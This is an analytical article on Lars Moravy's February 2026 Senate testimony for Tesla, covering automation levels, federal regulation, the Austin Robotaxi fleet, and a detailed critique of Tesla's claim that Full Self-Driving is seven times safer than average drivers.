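# Tesla's testimony on robotaxi safety at the US Senate Commerce hearing of February 2026

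## The hearing and the Tesla systems under discussion

On 4 February 2026 Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, testified on automated driving before the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles vehicle-safety law. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, and since June 2025 it has also run a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, that is meant to work without drivers. Moravy told the senators that automated driving is the next big gain in road safety, defended Tesla's reliance on cameras, and asked Congress for a national law. Much of the dispute over his testimony depends on which Tesla product a claim refers to. The version of Full Self-Driving sold to car owners needs an attentive human driver, while Tesla says the version in its taxis does not.

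### Why the committee met

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, convened the hearing under the title "Hit the Road, Mac: The Future of Self-Driving Cars". The committee's public notice, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), cited competition with China and differing state laws as reasons for the hearing. Congress has never passed a law specifically for automated vehicles, but roughly half the states have, and their laws differ considerably. During questioning, Cruz said that companies may run driverless cars commercially in Texas, Arizona and California, while New York, Massachusetts and Vermont still require a driver in the car (*Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, 2026, online transcript). California requires companies to submit operating data, and Florida and Michigan do not.

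The hearing's timing was related to surface transportation reauthorization, the renewal every few years of the law that pays for highways and transit, which was due in 2026. Cruz and the industry both wanted the renewal bill to include rules for automated vehicles. Farrah (2026) devoted his written evidence, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, to how the committee should use the renewal to create a federal framework. A House committee had held a hearing on draft legislation in mid-January. On the morning of the Senate hearing, Bloomberg Government reported in *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) that a pending House bill would allow more driverless cars on public roads but had no Senate counterpart yet.

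Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted the highway bill passed but was less sure that it should cover automated vehicles. Cantwell (2026) said in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, "I don't know whether this kind of legislation is the appropriate place". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, agreed with Cruz on this point and called for a bipartisan section on automated vehicles in the bill.

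The senators could also ask about recent incidents, most prominently those involving Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's cars in Austin had failed to yield to school buses more than two dozen times, according to Medill on the Hill, a student news service. CBS News reported in *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* that Waymo had issued a software fix in November but that violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened an inquiry in January. That month, a Waymo car hit a child near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries, and the company said she had run out from behind another vehicle.

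Drive Sweden, in *AV Politics Take Center Stage in the U.S* (2026), judged that these events and the push for a federal law had probably prompted the hearing. This is an inference, as the committee's notice mentions China, state laws, crashes due to human error and access for disabled people, but not Waymo's problems.

Four witnesses appeared. Moravy joined Tesla in 2010 and leads more than 6,000 engineers, technicians and analysts. Mauricio Peña is Waymo's chief safety officer. Jeff Farrah runs the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group. Bryant Walker Smith teaches law at the University of South Carolina and was the only witness not representing a company or trade group. Smith believes in the technology's potential but opposes stripping states of their authority over it. He told the committee that the company that develops and deploys an automated vehicle is its driver, so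 no car is driverless in the legal sense that matters to him. He also said that an automated vehicle is "only as safe as the companies responsible for it".

### Automation levels and Tesla's product names

Engineers describe automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by SAE International, a standards body. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises the whole time and remains the driver, even if the car allows hands-free driving. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, places and weather, that the company designed it for. If something goes wrong at Level 4, the car has to bring itself to a safe state, because nobody inside is responsible for taking over. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over when prompted. Level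 5 is Level 4 with no limits on where or when the system can drive.

The levels describe how the driving task is divided between the human and the car, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car that covers a thousand miles without help is still a Level 2 car, because its maker relies on the human to catch any mistake. A good record at Level 2 therefore does not by itself show whether the same software could drive alone.

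Autopilot is Tesla's oldest driver-assistance system, a Level 2 product intended mainly for highways. Moravy does not name it in his written testimony, but Cantwell discussed it at some length in her opening statement because it had been in use during fatal crashes, including one in her state.

FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is the more ambitious Level 2 product, which private owners also use on city streets. At the end of 2025, Tesla counted 1.1 million active users who had subscribed or paid up front. A footnote repeated throughout Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2025 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, reads: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous." Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, likewise says the driver of a customer's car is "responsible for remaining fully engaged in the driving operation".

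Tesla says its taxis run on software called FSD (Unsupervised). *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (Moravy, 2026) calls it "an evolution" of the supervised product and says Tesla trained it on more than 6.5 billion miles of real-world driving. Moravy classifies FSD (Supervised) as Level 2 and FSD (Unsupervised) as Level 4, which by his account means that the software handles "the entire dynamic driving task" and no human has to drive or keep watch. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching for anything that may require them. The crash figures in the testimony all come from FSD (Supervised), so they reflect software and a human driver working together.

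Moravy also writes in the testimony that Tesla is creating vehicles that drive "under all roadway and environmental conditions, without any need for human intervention". That is Level 5 on the SAE scale, which fits neither product, so it can only describe an aim. The Austin taxis served part of one metropolitan area, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* reports that Moravy told Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that Tesla restricts its Level 4 vehicles to an operational design domain.

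Robotaxi, with a capital letter, is the name of Tesla's taxi service. The service has no automation level of its own, because the level depends on the software in a particular car and the job of any employee in it. The service used the Model Y, the same compact sport utility vehicle that Tesla sells to the public. Tesla plans to add the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and was still fitting out the production line at the time of the hearing.

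### What the federal regulator does

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Under a 1966 act, it issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, seat belts and airbags. Where such a standard exists, states may not apply a different one to the same aspect of a car's performance, as Smith (2026) explains in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*. States have traditionally licensed drivers and made traffic rules, but this division of responsibility is hard to apply to a car that drives itself.

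Under US law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet every applicable standard, and NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale. Once cars are on sale, the agency buys and tests them, investigates suspected defects, and can order recalls. Tesla had already certified the Model Y as an ordinary car with a wheel and pedals. Because none of NHTSA's standards measures how well software drives, the company could use the Model Y as a driverless taxi without asking the agency for permission. The Cybercab is a harder case because some of the standards assume that a car has controls for a human.

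It is unclear whether the agency could do more if Congress asked. Cantwell said it had lost a quarter of its staff, its automation office had shrunk to four people at one point in 2025, and it had opened 41 percent fewer recall investigations that year than in 2024. Smith also thought the agency was far too small for the job.

The agency does receive crash reports. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which a system of Level 2 or higher was in use at the time or within the 30 seconds before. The 30-second window keeps a crash in the count even if the driver takes over just before impact. For Level 2 cars, companies must report only the more serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For cars at Level 3 and above, they must report lesser collisions as well.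 Raw crash counts for Robotaxi and FSD (Supervised) are therefore not comparable.

The order also doesn't produce a crash rate, because it collects crashes but not the miles the cars drove. The AV Safety Data Act, one of two bills Markey was promoting at the time, would make companies report mileage too. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential. Electrek, a news site that has long been critical of Tesla's promises, noted in its 16 February article *Tesla 'Robotaxi' status check* that Tesla had those descriptions blacked out in all nine of its Robotaxi reports up to that point.

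### Robotaxi on the day of the hearing

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025 with about ten Model Ys. According to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*, invited customers, many of them prominent online supporters of the company, paid a flat $4.20 for a ride in the south of the city between 6 a.m. and midnight, weather permitting. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat on every trip as a safety monitor.

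That arrangement lasted seven months. In December Tesla began testing cars with nobody inside, and on 22 January 2026, thirteen days before the hearing, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the first customer rides without a monitor, as Sriram (2026) reported for Reuters in *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without safety monitors in Austin*. Tesla's AI head, Ashok Elluswamy, specified that only "a few" cars would run this way at first, mixed in with the monitored ones, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026). On 28 January Tesla wrote to shareholders that it had begun removing monitors from customer rides "on a limited basis".

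When Moravy testified, most Robotaxis in Austin still had a Tesla employee aboard. The number without one is uncertain because Tesla published no figure. The best evidence comes from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website. *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It's Nowhere Near That* (Dnistran, 2026) cites the tracker for one unmonitored car on 22 January and eight a month later. Electrek, using the same tracker, wrote that the unmonitored cars had disappeared from it within a week of the announcement, and that other cars with safety staff had followed them while they ran. Both accounts can be true if the unmonitored cars ran intermittently. The number on 4 February was probably between zero and eight.

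The size of the whole fleet is also uncertain and depends largely on what counts as a robotaxi. Musk told investors in late January that Tesla was operating 500 of them across Austin and San Francisco, according to Fortune (2026). Electrek, using the independent trackers' count, put the total at about 200, with roughly 42 in Austin, and found that the Austin service was available only 19 percent of the time over two days in mid-February. On either total, most of the cars were in California, where a person sat in the driver's seat. Tesla's own list of cities marks the San Francisco Bay Area as "Safety Driver" and Austin as "Ramping Unsupervised". The company had not applied for the permit California requires for testing cars without a safety driver, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that its Bay Area operations use FSD (Supervised). Those cars were Level 2 taxis with human drivers.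 Austin was the only place where Tesla could claim to run a Level 4 service, although it had plans for seven more metropolitan areas by the middle of the year.

There was no official figure for Texas until late May, when new state rules required companies to register their driverless vehicles. Tesla registered 42. By then it had expanded to Dallas and Houston, so the tracker's estimate for February looks about right in scale, and Musk's figure of 500 is of little use for estimating the number of driverless cars.

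In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) reported that Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and had driven nearly 200 million miles with no one behind the wheel. Tesla, by comparison, had driven roughly 800,000 paid miles by mid-February, most of them with an employee in the car, according to Fortune (2026).

### Written testimony, opening statement and answers

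Moravy presented his views to the committee in three forms, which differ in content as well as length. The written testimony is a footnoted document that Tesla had time to check, and only it contains the definitions of the two FSD products, the training mileage and the crash figures. In his opening statement, a shortened version lasting about five minutes, Moravy said that automated vehicles "will dramatically cut accident rates" but gave no crash rate for any Tesla system.

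The Tesla witness's answers to senators are less polished than his written testimony but in some ways more informative, because the senators asked about subjects he had avoided in writing. He said only under questioning that Tesla would accept liability if an error in its driving software caused a crash, and only then defended the camera system against the charge that it lacks a backup.

The exchanges between senators and witnesses are also the hardest part of the hearing to quote accurately. The machine-generated online transcript attributes to Cruz a series of questions about data privacy that Senator John Curtis of Utah asked; Farrah's reply begins by thanking "Senator Curtis". The free version ends while Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico is asking about drunk driving. The Eno Center's summary covers the later exchanges, but it paraphrases and contains errors. For example, it bases Waymo's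 safety record on 170 million miles, while Peña said 127 million. The committee's video is the definitive source for exact wording.

Senators could also send the witnesses written questions after the hearing. Smith answered his on 27 February in a 21-page letter to three Democrats, including Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, who had asked why crash victims need access to a vehicle's data. He named Tesla as one of two examples of companies that had been "at best, sloppy" with such data.

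## The argument from human error

Moravy did not present his safety argument as a series of steps, but his written testimony and his answers to senators contain four:

1. Human behavior causes most crashes.
2. A computer does not tire, blink or get distracted.
3. Tesla's system already crashes less often than human drivers do.
4. Driverless cars will therefore cut road deaths.

The first step is a claim about crash statistics, and Moravy gives one figure for it. The second is true of any computer and needs no data, but it concerns what a computer lacks, not how well it drives. The third rests on Tesla's own crash figures for FSD (Supervised), which Moravy describes as a seven-fold improvement on the US average. The fourth is an expectation that fully autonomous vehicles "will only further these compelling safety statistics", and Moravy gives no crash data for driverless Teslas to support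 it.

Moravy's opening statement left out the crash figures and, with them, the third step of his argument, so the senators heard him go straight from human distraction to fewer crashes. He also softened the first step. In writing, he called human error "the leading cause of traffic fatalities", but aloud he called human behavior "one of the leading causes of accidents". The spoken claim is easier to defend but gives his conclusion less support, because removing one of several leading causes leaves the others in place.

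### How many deaths human behavior explains

Moravy gives one figure, that 3,908 people died in 2023 in crashes involving distracted or drowsy drivers. The number is probably a sum, because his footnote cites two NHTSA pages, one on distracted driving and one on drowsy driving. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives a total of 41,025 road deaths for that year, which makes Moravy's share about 9.5 percent. The true share is probably higher, because police often cannot tell after a crash whether a driver was looking at a phone or nodding off, but even twice that share would be less than a fifth of all road deaths.

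Drunk driving and speeding each account for far more deaths than distraction or drowsiness. Senator Luján put the toll from drunk driving at 10,000 to 12,000 deaths a year, which would be 24 to 29 percent of the 2023 total. Speeding was a factor in 29 percent of deaths in 2024, according to Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists*. These shares overlap because some drunk drivers also speed, and impaired drivers are especially common in fatal speeding crashes. On these figures, distraction, drowsiness, alcohol and speeding together play a part in at most about two-thirds of road deaths, and probably a good deal less.

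Human error could still be the leading cause, since sober, alert drivers within the speed limit also misjudge gaps and fail to notice pedestrians. But Cruz went further in his opening remarks, calling drunk and distracted driving the "overwhelming causes of roadway fatalities". Even with drowsy driving included, those causes account for less than 40 percent in the figures above.

The mix of causes matters because automation would not remove them all equally well. Distraction, drowsiness and drunkenness disappear if no human is driving. Speeding disappears only if the company programs the car to keep to the limit, and misjudgment disappears only if the software judges better than a person. None of these gains is assured with a system that a human driver still has to supervise, such as FSD (Supervised). Luján quoted a warning from NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, that someone who has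 a few cocktails and then puts a driver-assistance system in hands-free mode is still "a drunk driver".

### "Doesn't sleep, doesn't blink"

Cruz asked Moravy and Peña how many lives the widespread use of automated vehicles might save. Moravy gave no number. According to the transcript, *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, he said that automated driving was "without a shadow of a doubt" the next big jump in reducing deaths, because the computer "doesn't sleep, doesn't blink, and doesn't get tired". Peña cited Waymo's own measurement of its driverless cars, which found that they were 10 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash causing serious injury in the cities where Waymo operates.

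Moravy's description of the computer is correct, but the fact that a human made an error doesn't show that a machine would have avoided the crash. When investigators attribute a crash to human error, they identify what the driver did wrong without determining what a different driver would have done. Suppose a sober, attentive driver turns left across traffic and misjudges the speed of an oncoming motorcycle. To avoid that crash, a computer that never gets tired would still have to detect the motorcycle and estimate its speed better than the human did. Cantwell described a fatal crash in Washington State in which, by her account, Autopilot failed to recognize a stopped motorcycle. A human was supposed to be supervising, so both the software and the driver may have failed.

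Crash statistics also leave out the errors that people avoid or correct in time. In 2023 the US had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, or one for every 79 million miles. Human error can account for most deaths even though deaths are rare for the distance people drive. A computer has to match that record across all the driving that people do competently, as well as in the moments when they are careless.

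Machines also make errors. Smith gave the senators an example from 2023, in which a hit-and-run human driver struck a pedestrian and a robotaxi run by Cruise then dragged her about 20 feet. He also described a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because their requests for help overwhelmed the company's remote staff. Human drivers mostly lose concentration one at a time, whereas a software flaw is present in every car that runs the software. In principle a company can also repair every car at once, although Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after its first fix.

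Even a self-driving car that reacts quickly cannot prevent every collision. The Waymo car that hit the child in Santa Monica braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Peña told the committee that the car had responded faster than Waymo's model of an attentive human would have. If the model is right, the technology made the crash less severe but did not prevent it. That is a real benefit, but a smaller one than the zero deaths Moravy spoke of one day reaching.

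When Peters asked how legislators should think about relative safety, Smith suggested asking, for any crash, whether the system did at least as well as a human would have in the same situation, whether it did at least as well as competing technology, and whether it did better than the last system that failed. Moravy doesn't answer any of these questions in the second step of his argument.

### Had road deaths stopped falling?

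Moravy's claim about the "next big jump" also relied on the trend in deaths. He told Cruz that deaths had "stayed pretty flat" at about 40,000 a year for 20 years, which implies that conventional safety measures have done most of what they can. According to his written testimony, however, deaths and injuries rose in 2020 and 2021 after "30 years of steady reduction". The two accounts conflict for the years from about 2006 to 2019, and NHTSA's figures don't fit either one well.

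| Period | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2016 | 37,806 | 1.19 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2023 | 41,025 | 1.26 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |
| First half of 2026 (estimate) | 16,750 | 1.02 |

Between 2006 and 2010, deaths fell year over year for 17 quarters in a row. They rose by 15 percent between 2014 and 2016, then jumped during the pandemic. Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US traffic deaths fall in first half of 2026*, that the 2021 toll was the highest since 2005. Annual deaths therefore varied by more than 10,000 over the 20 years, though "pretty flat" is a tolerable description if one compares only the start and end.

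"Steady reduction" is harder to defend because deaths began rising after 2014, well before the pandemic. Moravy may have meant the rate per mile, since he wrote that deaths had increased "in frequency", but that rate also rose between 2014 and 2016.

Traffic deaths have fallen every year since 2021. The newest estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* of 10 November 2026, shows a 2.5 percent drop in the first half of the year. Nearly all of the drop came in the first quarter, and deaths fell only 0.2 percent in the second. If the estimates hold, the second quarter was the seventeenth in a row with a decline, matching the run that ended in 2010. In *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that counts deaths differently, reported a similar decline of 2 percent for the same six months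 but a higher total of 18,460.

Driverless cars cannot explain this improvement. By the hearing, Waymo had covered nearly 200 million driverless miles in its entire history, less than 0.01% of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2025. Some of the decline is probably the pandemic surge fading. Experts told Reuters that on the emptier roads of 2020 and 2021, some motorists expected fewer tickets and drove more dangerously, while others were more likely to drive after drinking or taking drugs at home.

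That explanation supports Moravy's first step, since changes in behavior seem to have sharply increased deaths. It also suggests that behavior can improve again while people are still driving. NHTSA points to police enforcement and to programs that let ambulance crews give blood before patients reach the hospital, but it doesn't estimate how many deaths either has prevented.

### Other countries and other technologies

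Smith's main objection was that the United States already knows how to prevent many of these deaths. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he wrote that driving in the US is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada and Australia, and that as a South Carolinian he was ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in the United Kingdom. He noted that automated vehicles do not explain these countries' safer roads.

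The South Carolina comparison looks somewhat high. The state had 1,038 road deaths in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Its population is about 5.5 million, so the rate was roughly 19 per 100,000 people. The British rate in 2023 was 2.48, according to BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau. South Carolina's rate was therefore between seven and eight times Britain's, although Smith may have used other years. He also wrote that US deaths had been increasing for 15 years, but they have declined since 2021.

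These corrections don't affect his point much. Using International Transport Forum data, Zipper (2026) reported in *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* that the US had almost 12 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2024, more than twice the rate in Australia, Israel or South Korea. Norway's rate in 2023 was 2.0 and Japan's was 2.6. According to FERSI's *New Publication from ERSO* (2026), the European Union had around 19,400 road deaths in 2025. That is little more than half the American number, although the EU has about 100 million more people.

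Americans drive more, which explains part of the gap in deaths per person. Deaths per mile are a better measure of how dangerous the driving itself is, and the US does poorly on that measure too. Its 2024 rate is equivalent to 7.4 deaths per billion kilometers, while three countries in the forum's report were below 3, according to Global NCAP's *Global Road Deaths Falling But Most Countries Off Track*.

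Norwegian and Japanese drivers also get tired and look at their phones. Their lower death rates suggest that the harm from human error depends heavily on speeds, roads and vehicles, as well as how often people make mistakes. Global NCAP, a car-safety organization, attributes the high toll on rural roads to faster traffic, slower emergency response and roads that are "less forgiving of driver error". Smith told senators that European roads are safer partly because new cars in the EU must meet safety requirements that don't apply to American cars. Part of the gap may be hard to close because American towns are spread out and people depend on cars, but governments can change vehicle standards and speed limits.

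Cantwell also pointed to automatic emergency braking, which leaves the human in charge but applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something. She said it reduces injuries from rear collisions by 60 percent and that such technologies were "saving lives today". Her figure covers injuries in one type of crash, not deaths overall, but it shows that software can correct a human error without taking over the driving. Smith and Luján favored another such technology, which would detect drunk drivers. Cruz was less enthusiastic about safety requirements for conventional cars and warned against "expensive junk mandates that make little to no real difference", without saying in that passage which ones he meant.

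The best reply on Tesla's behalf is that none of this is a reason to do without automated driving. Lower speeds and safer roads reduce harm with or without a human driver, and a driverless car could also prevent crashes that those measures would not. Peters called automated vehicles "part of that answer", and Smith agreed that they "could help, if we are careful about it". Smith also wrote that people should be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving".

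I find this reply convincing as a case for developing the technology, but it is weaker than what Moravy told the committee.

The benefits of driverless cars overlap with those of older measures, because a driverless car cannot prevent a death that emergency braking or a drunk-driver detector has already prevented. The benefits of driverless cars would also arrive slowly, because vehicles stay on the road for decades, as Smith pointed out. For years most Americans would still share the road with human drivers and would still need the older measures.

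## The claim that Full Self-Driving is seven times safer

According to Moravy's written testimony, Teslas with FSD (Supervised) engaged drive an average of 5.1 million miles before a major collision and 1.5 million before a minor one, against US averages of 699,000 and 229,000. The ratios are about 7.3 and 6.6, which Moravy summed up as a "seven-fold improvement". Tesla made much the same claim to customers on its product page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, where it put the advantage away from highways at five-fold.

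Moravy's arithmetic is right, but the two numbers in each ratio measure different things. Tesla's own data show that Full Self-Driving has about a twofold advantage over manually driven Teslas on the same types of road. Even this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the software.

### How Tesla builds the numbers

The figures for FSD come from sensors in the cars. In Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, evidence prepared for European regulators, a collision is major if it fires an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner. It is minor if nothing fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometers per hour within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before, regardless of who was to blame. It then divides the miles driven with FSD by the number of collisions.

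No one has sensor data for every car in America, so Tesla calculates the US average from federal data. It divides the Federal Highway Administration's figure for total miles driven by all vehicles by an estimate of how many vehicles were in crashes. The estimate comes from NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System, which covers police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed.

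That gives a figure for major collisions only. To estimate minor ones, Tesla assumed that the ratio of minor to major collisions is the same for Americans in general as for people driving Teslas by hand. In the European dashboard, hand-driven Teslas had about 3.05 minor collisions for every major one, and dividing 699,000 by 3.05 gives 229,000. Any error in the US average for major collisions therefore carries over to the "US average" for minor ones. Tesla similarly used data from its own fleet to split the US average between highways and other roads, because the government sources have no comparable breakdown.

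### Airbag crashes and tow-away crashes

The largest measured mismatch is in crash severity. Tesla counts one of its own cars only if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, but the US average also includes the many crashes in which a car needed towing and no airbag deployed. The average also seems to include vehicles that drove away, since Tesla calculates it by counting every vehicle in a crash where at least one needed towing. Both differences make FSD look safer relative to the average driver.

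Reuters quantified this bias in an investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy, published on 28 May 2026. They started with an earlier, stronger version of the claim. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, had told investors that a car on FSD was "10x safer", and the chair of Tesla's board, Robyn Denholm, repeated the ten-fold claim in November.

Tesla's quarterly safety reports at that time combined FSD with Autopilot. For the first quarter of 2025, they gave one crash every 7.44 million miles, according to InsideEVs, an electric-car news site. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) gives the national average in use that year as one crash every 702,000 miles. Tesla's figure for miles per crash was therefore 10.6 times the national average.

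Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. The ten-fold advantage shrank to about three-fold. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked his calculations and agreed. The data combine FSD and Autopilot, so the result isn't an estimate for FSD alone. Benedetti also warned that the result doesn't mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because he had corrected only one of several flaws in Tesla's method.

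In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the figures. Autopilot had raised the average distance between crashes because drivers use it mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Its removal is probably the main reason the claim fell from tenfold to sevenfold. But Tesla kept the tow-away average, so the figures Moravy gave the Senate contain the same mismatch. If Benedetti's factor of three applies to them, the ratio falls from 7.3 to about 2.4.

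Tesla says it chose the tow-away database because it is the closest match for its own major collisions. Of NHTSA's two other suitable databases, one is limited to fatal crashes and the other covers police-reported crashes of all kinds, about 72 percent of which involved only property damage in 2023. The tow-away database falls between them. This is a reasonable argument for using the database, but not for counting every vehicle in it. According to Reuters, the same federal data include crashes in which airbags deployed, so Tesla could have used those alone.

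Tesla also mentions a limitation that may bias the comparison against it. Its cars log crashes automatically, whereas the government's figures depend on someone calling the police, and NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of crashes with injuries go unreported. If the same share of tow-away crashes went unreported, correcting for it would raise the ratio from 7.3 to about 10.7. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the police usually find out about a crash that leaves a car undrivable.

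### New Teslas and old cars

The average Tesla on US roads is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters. Almost all carmakers have added features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in recent years. Comparing FSD with the whole US fleet therefore counts the benefits of driving a newer car as benefits of FSD.

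Phil Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argued that the useful question is whether a Tesla is safer with FSD on than with it off. Koopman is an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles. Tesla publishes figures that go some way towards an answer. These are the North American counts from its February 2026 update, as given in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), with the US average for comparison:

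| Group | Miles driven | Major collisions | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD (Supervised) on | 4.4 billion | 830 | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | 35 billion | more than 16,000 | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven by hand, without those features | 214 million | 250 | 855,000 |
| All US vehicles (tow-away crashes) | 3.3 trillion | nearly 5 million | 660,000 |

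FSD is 8.0 times better than the US average in this update. A Tesla driven by hand, with ordinary features such as emergency braking, is 3.3 times better than the same average, so FSD is 2.4 times better than those Teslas.

Tesla describes the comparison within its own fleet as "the most direct and statistically valid" one, and says that the US average only reinforces the conclusion. That is the best available defense of its method, because the evidence for FSD then doesn't depend on the tow-away data. It doesn't help Moravy much, though, because the only comparison he gave the senators was with the US average.

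The corrections for severity and age can't simply be multiplied together. Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes the airbag mismatch and most of the age gap in one step, and still leaves a ratio of 2.4. Teslas without active safety features are mostly early Model S and Model X cars, and they crash about 2.6 times as often per mile as newer Teslas. Dividing 7.3 by three for the airbag mismatch and then by 2.6 for age would give slightly less than one, which could be misread as showing that FSD does nothing.

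These results fit together only if manually driven modern Teslas set off their airbags about as often per mile as the average American vehicle, which is much older. That is surprising if new safety features help as much as the researchers think. Tesla's count may be broader, since it includes crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fires, and newer cars may have more airbags. Tesla owners may also drive differently from other drivers. The published data can't separate these explanations, which is another reason to prefer the comparison within the fleet.

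The Teslas in the two groups also differ somewhat. In the European dashboard, Tesla limits the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of its driving computer. It defines the main hand-driven group only by the cars' safety features, so that group probably includes older cars.

### Easier roads and easier moments

A larger share of FSD driving than of manual driving takes place on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. The European dashboard is the best source on how much this affects the comparison, because it separates the figures by road type. Tesla says it validated the data over several months with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The figures below are for North America from January to October 2025, and the manually driven cars all have active safety features.

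| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Same, by hand | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial road | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

On all roads combined, FSD had one major collision every 5.0 million miles and the hand-driven cars had one every 2.0 million, a ratio of about 2.5. The figures in the table can be adjusted for the mix of roads. If the hand-driven cars had driven the FSD group's miles on each type of road, at their own crash rates, they would have had about 750 major collisions compared with the FSD group's 382, a ratio of almost exactly two.

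The road mix inflates the seven-fold claim too. If FSD had been used on the same mix of roads as the manually driven fleet, it would have had a major collision about every 3.8 million miles instead of every 5.0 million. This adjustment alone would cut the ratio from 7.3 to about 5.6, if other Americans divide their driving between highways and streets much as Tesla owners do.

Koopman calculated a similar ratio for highways, 1.8, by dividing the 8.9 million miles per major collision in Tesla's November 2025 report by the roughly 5 million for manually driven Teslas. He also complained that Tesla had not clearly defined "highway". Rural state routes are far more dangerous than interstates, so a loose definition could mean comparing FSD's miles on interstates with other drivers' miles on rural roads. The European dashboard partly addresses this complaint by defining a highway as a high-speed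 road with limited access.

Sorting by road type doesn't account for drivers choosing from moment to moment whether to use FSD. A driver can turn it off in heavy rain, at a confusing junction or in a construction zone, and any crash that follows will usually count against human driving. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. Owners who pay for FSD may also be safer drivers to begin with, or live in places with better roads.

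This selection probably favors FSD, but nobody outside Tesla can say by how much. The effect could be large, because hand-driven Teslas in the table crash almost five times as often per mile on local streets as on highways, a bigger difference than the two-fold advantage in question. FSD also accounted for only about 7 percent of the miles in the data set, a share small enough to have come mostly from easier driving. On the other hand, Koopman points to anecdotes of drunk people relying on FSD to get home, and such trips would make the system's record look worse.

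Tesla has been franker about this in Europe than it was in the Senate. In the dashboard, Tesla states that its fleet data do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It asks regulators to read the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". In testimony that contained no such caution, Moravy told senators that FSD's performance "has already demonstrated how much safer roadways can be".

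### Crashes that may be missing

Tesla's five-second window is much shorter than the 30 seconds in NHTSA's Standing General Order. If FSD drifts toward a barrier, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving, but NHTSA would require a report if it was serious enough. Tesla says it uses a window because drivers need time to notice a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that people can need much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger.

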